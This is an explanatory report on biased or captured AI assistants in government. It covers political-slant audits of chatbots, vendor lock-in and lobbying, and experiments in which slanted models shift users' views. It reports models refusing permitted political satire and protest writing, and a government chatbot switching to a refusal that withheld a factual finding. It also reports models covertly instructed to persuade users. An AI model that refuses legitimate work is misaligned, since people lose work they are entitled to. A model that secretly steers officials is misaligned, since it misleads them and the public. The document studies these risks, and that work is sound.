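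Forcing a model to choose exaggerates any lean, because a model that rates one party's candidates very slightly higher might name them nearly every time. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how much Grok would slant a briefing. OpenAI also objected that the test used its interface for developers, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. This objection is weaker for governments, because a department that builds its own assistant may well use the developer interface. Parikh also used simple prompts to get around the refusals in the consumer apps, and got largely similar recommendations.

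Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on its web searches. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, and with access it drew partly on conservative sources, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some requests to Grok, so a published system prompt may not include every instruction the model receives. These findings don't establish that anyone at the company chose the sources or instructions to help Republicans.

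### America.gov and DeepSeek

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov to help the public find federal information and services. When asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Democratic politicians quickly publicised such answers. The next day the chatbot answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

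It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. Chatbots' answers vary by chance, but a refusal worded as a general rule looks more like the result of a new instruction or filter. The reason for such a rule could be innocent, as a government might want to keep a help desk out of politics. The chatbot also still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

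If the administration made the change to protect Trump, the case would meet the test of deliberate action for an officeholder's benefit. It would also show that an operator can help itself without making a model lie, because the second answer contained nothing false but left out a finding in the government's own records.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for political bias. The State Department has a test called CCP-Narrative-Bench, named after the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne cite both and believe the State Department's test can reliably identify systematic bias.

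The United States is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but the academic audit, which found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China of nine models, supports the suspicion of pro-China bias. Neither kind of test can show whether anyone ordered that bias.

### Restrictive speech laws and foreign users

A government's laws might affect a model's answers even for people who live elsewhere. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in March 2026 by asking each of ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

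On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Claude, which would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king.

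The averages hide large differences between models. Each percentage below rests on about 200 requests.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

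Government pressure alone doesn't explain these figures. DeepSeek's models had about the same gap as American models from Meta and Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger one. Google's two models behaved quite differently, which a company-wide agreement to spare foreign rulers would not explain. The models, especially the Claude models, also refused unusually many requests about Taiwan, although Taiwan protects free speech. They may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems rather than to the law.

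The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be training data, tuning, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. The models' own explanations don't help, because some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump or King Charles when asked.

The refusal rates for protest flyers may not carry over to policy work such as a diplomat's briefing. When the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions about governments and leaders, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. But when the models answered, they were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive authorities, often because of the danger to protesters. An official asking how justified a protest movement was could mistake a safety warning for a judgement on the movement's merits.

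### American rules on neutrality

The American government can influence developers as a large customer and as a regulator. The White House has used its buying power through the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Banerjee and Aarne cite the order when they recommend purchasing guidelines that require ideological neutrality in the models agencies use. A developer that refused such terms would lose the sales. If it changes its main model to satisfy them, its other customers get the changed model too.

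The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would reach private customers directly. On 1 July 2026 it asked for comments on a statement about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful answers, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them, which is illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

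The FTC applies this argument even to companies that steer their models in order to obey a state law. It singles out Colorado, whose revised AI law can make developers liable when customers' use of their products leads to discriminatory outcomes. The previous December, Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency had not said whether or when it would issue a final version.

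Supporters of such rules can point to real leanings. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats almost every time, and Ceron's team found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset it examined. Voters didn't choose those leanings, and a government that did nothing would accept them in its own briefings. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests for political bias, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that government systems still need independent oversight to stay free from "both foreign influence and domestic capture". The FTC's emphasis on undisclosed aims is also sensible, since a customer who knows about a leaning can allow for it.

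A neutrality rule requires somebody to decide what counts as neutral. Banerjee and Aarne, who want such rules, concede that developers have no clear technical target because people hold incompatible views of political balance. They expect official assessments of bias to be politically fraught. An administration that judges the models has an interest in their answers, and developers that want its contracts have reason to guess which answers it would like.

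The American measures give some grounds for this worry. The order's title names only one side's bias, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final statement would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The FTC also gives attempts to correct "historical injustices" as an example of distortion. The example is fair if a developer falsifies a historical fact. But if a model has learned from biased lending records, leaving its recommendations uncorrected preserves the lenders' bias, and calling that version neutral is a political choice.

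In *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. This criticism of the FTC's story is fair, because there is little public evidence that companies secretly distort facts. It is less fair to the general concern about slanted models, because the Convovo study also measured leanings, whatever their cause.

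A rule that required developers to disclose deliberate steering and to have their models answer matched questions about both parties in the same way would be easier to defend than one that let officials judge a model's ideology. But even the first rule could do harm if developers found that the easiest way to comply was to have their models refuse to answer. The America.gov chatbot's second answer about the 2020 election would pass a test for partisan slant, but it is less useful than the first.

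Neutrality between political parties also doesn't rule out most of the bias a commercial interest would want. Suppose both main parties support the data-centre exemption because they want the investment. A vendor could tune its assistant to play down the lost revenue, and the assistant would still treat the two parties alike.

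## What happens when the vendor's contract becomes the route of influence?

A vendor has to sell a ministry its assistant before it can slant the advice the ministry gets. The contract then determines who may inspect the system prompt, who may test the assistant and how hard it would be to replace. The vendor can gain influence at every stage of the purchase, from the first description of what the ministry needs to the renewal years later, and most of what it does is ordinary selling.

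### Requirements and free trials

A purchase should start with the buyer's problem. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. GSA's *Buy SI* advises agencies to focus on what they need done, not on particular vendors' products. A vendor has an advantage if the requirement describes something that only it sells. If a finance ministry asks for an assistant that works inside its existing office software, the company that makes the software is very likely to win the contract.

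Agencies sometimes get AI without writing a requirement. Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a group that works on public purchasing, points out that AI also arrives through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software agencies already own. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes its partnerships with AI vendors as "collaborations" and not procurement, on the grounds that it means to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. Such collaboration can be a sensible way to find out what officials need, but a vendor that helps define those needs is well placed to meet them.

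The largest near-free trial is OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates prices for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025), Claude for $1 (GSA) and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (GSA). By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). All three offers were due to end on 30 September 2026.

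| Product | First price | What happened at the deadline | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | A new agreement started on 1 October | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | GSA and Anthropic extended the offer to 31 October, then made a new agreement | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Google extended the offer | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

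*Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the dates for Claude's extension. Grok and Perplexity also cost agencies less than a dollar until March 2027.

GSA defends the cheap offers as a way for agencies to try new technology before going through a long purchasing process. In its announcement of the new ChatGPT agreement, GSA (2026) credits the AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion while giving roughly 3.5 million employees access. That is about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the saving against normal prices, the vendors gave up about that much revenue to give officials access to their products. They presumably expect to earn it back, though the prospect of ordinary future sales would be enough to explain the discounts.

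Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, predicted that the government would pay later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. Federal purchasing rules warn against introductory prices below cost because the buyer loses bargaining power once it depends on the product.

The renewals only partly confirm this. OpenAI and Anthropic still give large discounts for more than two years, and neither requires a minimum purchase. But agencies now pay by the token, and a percentage discount limits the bill only if list prices and usage stay the same. The analyst firm Gartner says these costs are hard to predict because vendors are not open about how they count and bill for tokens (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

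Microsoft had made the government a similar offer a few years earlier. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares this offer to the OneGov deals and warns that there is no such thing as a free lunch. The comparison is fair for sales methods, but an AI system can also produce recommendations on matters such as tax, which a security upgrade does not.

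### What the buyer can find out before signing

A federal agency can use a cloud service only if FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products, has approved it or is considering its application. GSA encourages agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have given, which saves money but also favours the vendor that was approved first.

The approval relies on outside assessors to verify the vendors' security claims. ProPublica found that the vendors pay these assessors, which gives the assessors a reason not to disappoint their clients. But even an honest assessor would be unlikely to discover slanted advice, because a security review tests whether an intruder could steal the ministry's files. An assistant that always leaves the lost revenue out of its tax briefings could easily pass.

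Buyers therefore depend heavily on what vendors tell them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the FactSheet, a form that a coalition of American state and local governments created for AI vendors to fill in. More than 300 public bodies use the form, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

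Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but only 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of quality without giving a number. Other vendors gave numbers that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products.

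The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, and vendors saw them as a chance to advertise but worried about what competitors might learn. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that they are accurate. Some buyers don't want the detail, including a city finance specialist who said, "I don't care about the programming."

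These tools did jobs like reviewing building permits, and the vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT or Copilot. The scores also measure how much vendors wrote down, and several interviewees treated the form as a starting point, expecting that a buyer could learn more by talking to them. But many agencies lack the expertise to question a vendor's claims, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

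Even a fully completed form would have limited value for a ministry worried about capture, because an assistant could answer 90% of factual questions correctly and still put the industry's preferred option first every time. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the federal government's purchasing memo on neutral AI lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. GSA has since drafted a contract clause for AI. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, thinks the clause identifies the right problem but goes much too far.

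What a buyer learns before signing can also go out of date, because the vendor or operator can change the model afterwards. One vendor in the FactSheet study disclosed only that it updated its product "frequently". In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration itself began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. Its staff could keep asking Elsa the same questions while a different company's model answered them. If a vendor replaced the model behind the finance ministry's assistant without notice, the ministry's earlier tests on the electricity tax would apply to a product it no longer had.

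### Britain's retreat from Redbox

The British government built its own AI assistant, Redbox, and then gave it up. Before Redbox, civil servants had no language model they could use for sensitive documents, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, according to DSIT's official record. The government's Incubator for AI built Redbox to fill the gap. Officials used it to summarise policy and prepare briefings, and the record also mentions policy development. More than 6,000 users sent it 1.3 million messages, according to the incubator's page *Building better government*.

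Meanwhile, the government was testing the commercial alternative. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 government employees from September to December 2024. Microsoft later publicised the result, a saving of 26 minutes a day. The incubator retired Redbox in 2025 because departments could now get Copilot and Gemini. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* gives the more specific reason that the Microsoft packages the government had already bought included similar tools.

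A bundled assistant is hard to compete with because it seems free to a department that has already paid for it, while an in-house tool needs developers every year. The vendor's assistant can end up advising on policy without being chosen as the best tool for that job, because the department chose the vendor long ago for word processing and email. The government has since closed other internal pilots too, including Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*.

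Redbox still left the government dependent on vendors, because it ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the *Guardian* report *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025). But the government controlled the software around the models, including the system prompt and the retrieval settings, and could choose among the three companies' models. A department that moves to Copilot gets that software from Microsoft as well, so one company can influence more of the steps between a question and its answer.

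The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox. It had got Redbox running in a month, then changed it so much that it renamed it DBT Assist, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). One of its tools, the Submissions Checker, reviews drafts that officials write for ministers. A policy adviser praised it as an "independent pair of eyes" that challenges a draft's argument and evidence, so it matters a great deal who writes its instructions. If the checker regularly required more evidence for an exemption's costs than for its benefits, officials would learn to leave the costs out. The department publishes its code, which makes such a slant easier to find.

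### Why a ministry stays with a vendor it has doubts about

Lock-in occurs when changing supplier would cost a buyer more than putting up with the present one. Suppose the finance ministry has 10,000 users and must decide whether to renew its assistant for three years. A rival would charge £200 per user per year, or £6 million in total, while the present vendor wants £8 million.

Leaving has its own costs. Four hours of retraining for each user, at £40 an hour, comes to £1.6 million. Reconnecting the ministry's document stores and rebuilding its saved workflows costs another £900,000, and a new tender and security approval cost £500,000. The switching cost is therefore £3 million, and the ministry stays while

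extra price + perceived harm from skewed advice < switching cost.

Suppose also that the assistant favours the data-centre exemption, and that this causes £5 million of harm over the three years. The ministry's decision depends on how much of that harm it notices.

| Share of the harm that the ministry notices | Extra price | Perceived harm | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2m | £0 | £2m | Stays |
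| A tenth | £2m | £0.5m | £2.5m | Stays |
| All of it | £2m | £5m | £7m | Leaves |

The ministry has to notice more than £1 million of harm, a fifth of the total, before it leaves the vendor. Below that level, it can rationally renew the contract even if it knows the advice is somewhat biased. In practice it may tolerate more harm, because taxpayers bear the harm while the ministry pays the switching cost from its own budget.

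The vendor also has a reason to hide the slant, because each pound of harm the ministry notices lowers the price the vendor can charge by a pound. If the ministry notices nothing, the vendor can raise its price by almost another £1 million without losing the customer.

Making it easier to switch solves only part of this. If the ministry could switch freely, it would leave over the high price or any bias it could see. But it would not account for bias it couldn't see, so it would have no reason to avoid a biased assistant that cost the same as an unbiased one, and it would choose the biased one if it were a pound cheaper.

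Switching vendors also gets harder with use. It is very easy on the first day of a $1 trial, but after a year staff have built up saved projects, favourite prompts and habits. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, and told a webinar that she would weep if she lost a Claude account and all its projects.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use them, which left agencies with projects to unwind (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that GSA removed Anthropic from its AI platform and main supplier list, and that HHS confirmed it was complying.

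Yet in October HHS announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it defined as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". It thus made the product it already had the requirement for its next purchase. The notice listed general functions like chat, drafting and summarising, which many assistants offer. Tillipman told Alder that it looked like an admission of dependence.

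However, HHS said the contract was a stopgap before an open competition, and staff may have preferred Claude. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, started moving Elsa to Gemini, so agencies can switch at least a single tool. But HHS evidently found it easier to keep paying than to have its whole workforce change assistants by the end of the month.

### Vendors that also lobby

The companies that sell AI advisers also spend heavily to influence the decisions those advisers may inform. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

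Those figures leave out Microsoft and Google, which led the spending in a broader count. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total is inflated because it includes the full value of filings that also cover other issues, but it omits the companies' in-house lobbyists. It also includes money from AI companies' opponents, such as the record industry's trade association, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

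Lobbying is only part of the spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a pro-Trump group $25 million, more than three times what the three companies spent on lobbying in that record quarter.

An AI vendor can lobby Congress and sell to it at the same time. Members have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session, and the OneGov agreements cover the legislative branch as well as federal agencies. A congressional aide can therefore ask ChatGPT to summarise a bill that OpenAI's lobbyists are trying to change. The aide is likely to see that summary as neutral, unlike one from a lobbyist.

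The companies don't all want the same laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Lobbying figures show that a vendor has a stake in a decision, and sometimes how large that stake is, but not which way the vendor would slant an assistant if it chose to.

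### Has any vendor done this?

No public case shows a vendor using a government contract to slant policy advice. The evidence from OneGov, HHS and Redbox is about prices, dependence and control, and Dudley's stories about Microsoft and the security assessors are about sales and conflicts of interest. Together, this evidence shows only that a vendor could get into a position to slant advice and be hard to remove.

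The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few people could find one. Officials' questions are mostly secret, and the vendors in the FactSheet study rarely disclosed enough for a buyer to check their products.

A better reason for doubt is that a large vendor has a lot to lose. About 500 American government organisations use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Suppose that slanting one ministry's advice would save a vendor £10 million in tax, while exposure would cost it £500 million in sales to other customers. The slant pays only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. Large vendors would therefore be foolish to try anything crude. But the chance could easily be below 2% for a subtle preference that nobody tests for, and a small contractor with a single government customer would have much less to lose.

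There is also a strong case for buying from commercial vendors despite these risks. The British government built its Redbox assistant on vendors' models to give officials a tool similar in quality to commercial ones. Once commercial products matched Redbox in other respects, its developers could move to other work, such as a chatbot for the public. An agency that lacks the expertise to check a vendor's claims might also struggle to build a safe system of its own.

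Refusing to buy an AI system can make security worse. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An official who pastes a draft budget into a personal account may be using the same model that the ministry declined to buy, but with no contract to protect the data and no ministry record of the advice.

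Competition is the best commercial argument against this risk. GSA's list includes assistants from five companies, and the new agreements for ChatGPT and Claude have no minimum spend, so an agency can buy both and compare their answers. If OpenAI slanted its model towards a law that would hurt Anthropic, Anthropic would have no reason to give Claude the same slant. But this check fails when the vendors want the same thing. An official who asked Copilot about the electricity tax and then checked the answer with Gemini would be using products from Microsoft and Google, which both own data centres and stood to gain from the exemption.

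## Does skewed advice change what officials decide?

Briefings slanted by a lobby or vendor matter only if they influence officials. Experiments show fairly clearly that slanted models shift the opinions and choices of ordinary people. The evidence on officials is much thinner, and some of it is reassuring.

### What happens when people work with a slanted model

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that resembles drafting a briefing. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

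People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. But the researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and the assistant's suggestions strongly favoured one side.

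*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether biased chatbots could change a simulated budget decision. In the study, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant drafted a plan, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats who got a conservative chatbot moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who got a liberal chatbot moved about the same amount the other way.

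Those figures compare each person's first and final plans. Four of the eight changes behind them were clear when compared with the results for people who used a neutral chatbot, and the other four could have been due to chance. The slanted chatbots used mostly the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different aspects of the choice, such as fairness or the safety of citizens, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct.

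Newer work suggests that a model's text can influence people even if they don't accept it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a slanted autocomplete tool. Participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the tool's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The opinions of people who accepted none of the tool's suggestions also shifted. An official who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft may therefore still pick up its slant.

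Opinions are easy to change in a survey, so *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a real choice. Its 2,012 participants each picked an e-book to receive after the study, without knowing that the researchers were promoting a random fifth of the catalogue. When people used an ordinary search engine that put promoted books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot told to persuade them. The result was similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

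When the chatbot listed the promoted books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, not clearly more than with the search engine. This is weak evidence against the Foundation for American Innovation's worry about which policy option a model puts first. The arguments a model gives for an option may matter more than the order in which it lists the options.

The promotion also worked less well when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. The share of participants choosing a promoted book fell to 40.7%, which is still about twice what chance would produce. The stakes were low, since about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. A finance ministry deciding on a tax exemption has much more reason to think carefully.

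### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

People often fail to notice a slant, and noticing it may not protect them. The most encouraging evidence on warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Without a warning, their opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A short warning that AI can be told to persuade and may present information selectively cut that movement by about half.

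| Experiment | Did people notice the slant? | Did a warning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 10% saw an imbalance when the assistant shared their view, 30% when it didn't | Not tested |
| Fisher and colleagues | 54% did | Not tested, but people who noticed shifted about as much as the rest |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced | A disclaimer left people strongly susceptible |
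| Salvi and colleagues | 22% reported bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, 15% when it hid its intent | Labels and a warning cut promoted choices from 61% to 56%, which could be chance |
| Orchinik and Rand | Not reported | Yes, by about half |

The warnings in the autocomplete and political experiments may have worked differently because their content differed. The autocomplete disclaimer resembled the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which prompts people to look for errors, but a slanted briefing may not contain any. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about motive, so it gave people a reason to ask what the chatbot had left out.

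Telling participants which side the chatbot would argue worked no better than the general warning. The e-book labels identified exactly what the chatbot was promoting, and most people still chose a promoted book. But someone may reasonably accept a sponsored novel that sounds good, whereas an official has a duty to ask who benefits from a recommendation. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation, while an official who saw the same notice every morning might soon stop reading it.

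### Officials and other professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Officials prone to it would follow a computer's advice more readily than a person's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* by giving people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Across three studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants, they found no automation bias.

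This finding shows only that people did not give the algorithm extra weight, not that they ignored it. Officials often take advice from human experts, so an AI adviser they trusted only as much as an economist could still influence many decisions. The predictions also came without the fluent arguments a chatbot can supply.

The 904 participants in the second study were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would do badly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it appeared whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm led to discrimination, and the researchers suggest that the scandal explains the difference.

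If selective adherence extends to policy advice, a slanted adviser would have the most influence on officials who already partly agree with it. But the mayors in the budget experiment also moved towards the positions of chatbots from the opposing side.

Training may help people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at the American military academy West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets made a first guess, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the nine-country survey in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

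In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, which suggests they paid attention to its quality.

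Some of the gap may have other causes. The public sample took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, though the gap persisted after the researchers allowed for this. More importantly, everyone in the easier trials could check the advice by comparing the shapes of the wings and tail with a guide, but an official deciding whether an electricity tax exemption is worth the lost revenue has no such guide.

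Other research on professionals suggests that the conditions they work under matter as much as their expertise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), more experienced pathologists relied less on AI, while time pressure increased reliance on it. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability.

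A policy official may have years of experience and a critical boss, but may also have to answer a complex question by that afternoon. Colleagues who review the draft can catch a false figure more easily than a missing argument, because they see only what the draft includes. AlgorithmWatch warns that chatbot answers may pass up to senior officials and ministers without anyone looking at the trade-offs.

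The effect on experienced officials is therefore probably smaller than on the public, but unlikely to be zero. No published experiment seems to have given working officials a deliberately slanted chatbot and followed their briefings through review to a decision.

### The April 2025 tariffs

The American tariff formula of April 2025 is the best-known case in which a chatbot may have influenced a real policy. The formula, which matched several chatbots' advice on trade deficits, divided the US trade deficit with each country by American imports from that country and halved the result. According to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. If officials did take it from a chatbot, they used it despite those warnings.

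The resemblance between the tariff formula and the chatbots' answers doesn't prove that officials got the formula from a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is one of the simplest ways to turn a trade imbalance into a tariff rate, so an official with a spreadsheet could have come up with it. Chatbots learn from what people have written about trade, and officials may have read the same things. Observers also questioned the chatbots after the announcement, when they already knew which answer they were looking for, and a chatbot with web access could have found the formula in the news.

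The match is stronger evidence of chatbot use if officials were unlikely to choose this formula without a chatbot. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that officials asked one, and that officials who asked would choose this formula 90% of the time. If those who didn't ask would choose it 50% of the time, seeing the formula raises the probability of chatbot use only to 64%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. If they would choose it just 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. Nobody knows whether 50% or 5% is closer to the true rate. Chat logs or dated drafts could settle whether officials used a chatbot, but none are public.

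### Why a small lean adds up

A slanted adviser could do a lot of harm without deciding anything as dramatic as a tariff schedule. Suppose officials across a government write 1,000 briefings on whether to grant an industry some concession, and their AI adviser would normally recommend it in 50% of them. An interested party raises this to 60%, so 100 briefings change from "no" to "yes". If the briefing is decisive in 30% of cases, the number of changed decisions is

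1,000 × (0.60 − 0.50) × 0.30 = 30.

All 30 changed decisions help the industry. If unrelated mistakes in different offices had changed 30 decisions instead, each change would be about as likely to hurt the industry as to help it, so the net shift would typically be only five or six decisions in one direction.

A single office would see little sign of the skew. If it wrote ten of the briefings, an average of six would recommend in favour instead of five, and an unbiased adviser would produce six or more 38% of the time by chance. A lobbyist who wanted the same result from human advisers would have to persuade people in many offices, any of whom might reveal the lobbying.

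The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a few AI companies could multiply their power by subtly nudging the models that offices in every branch of government share. It does not measure this effect. Human advisers can also share biases, as when economists who trained at the same few universities have the same blind spots. But their views don't all change at once, whereas a software update can change the advice that every office using the model receives on the same day.

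How far a shared model pushes every office in the same direction depends on how it responds to the user's opinion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested this on six current models with 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. They first made each model choose a side, then wrote to it as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through.

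On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly agreed with whichever side the user leaned towards. Grok 4.6 tended to favour its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. A model that agrees with the user would advise an office that likes the data-centre exemption to support it and a sceptical office to oppose it. That is bad advice, but the errors don't all help the industry. A model that favours its own side would steer both offices the same way.

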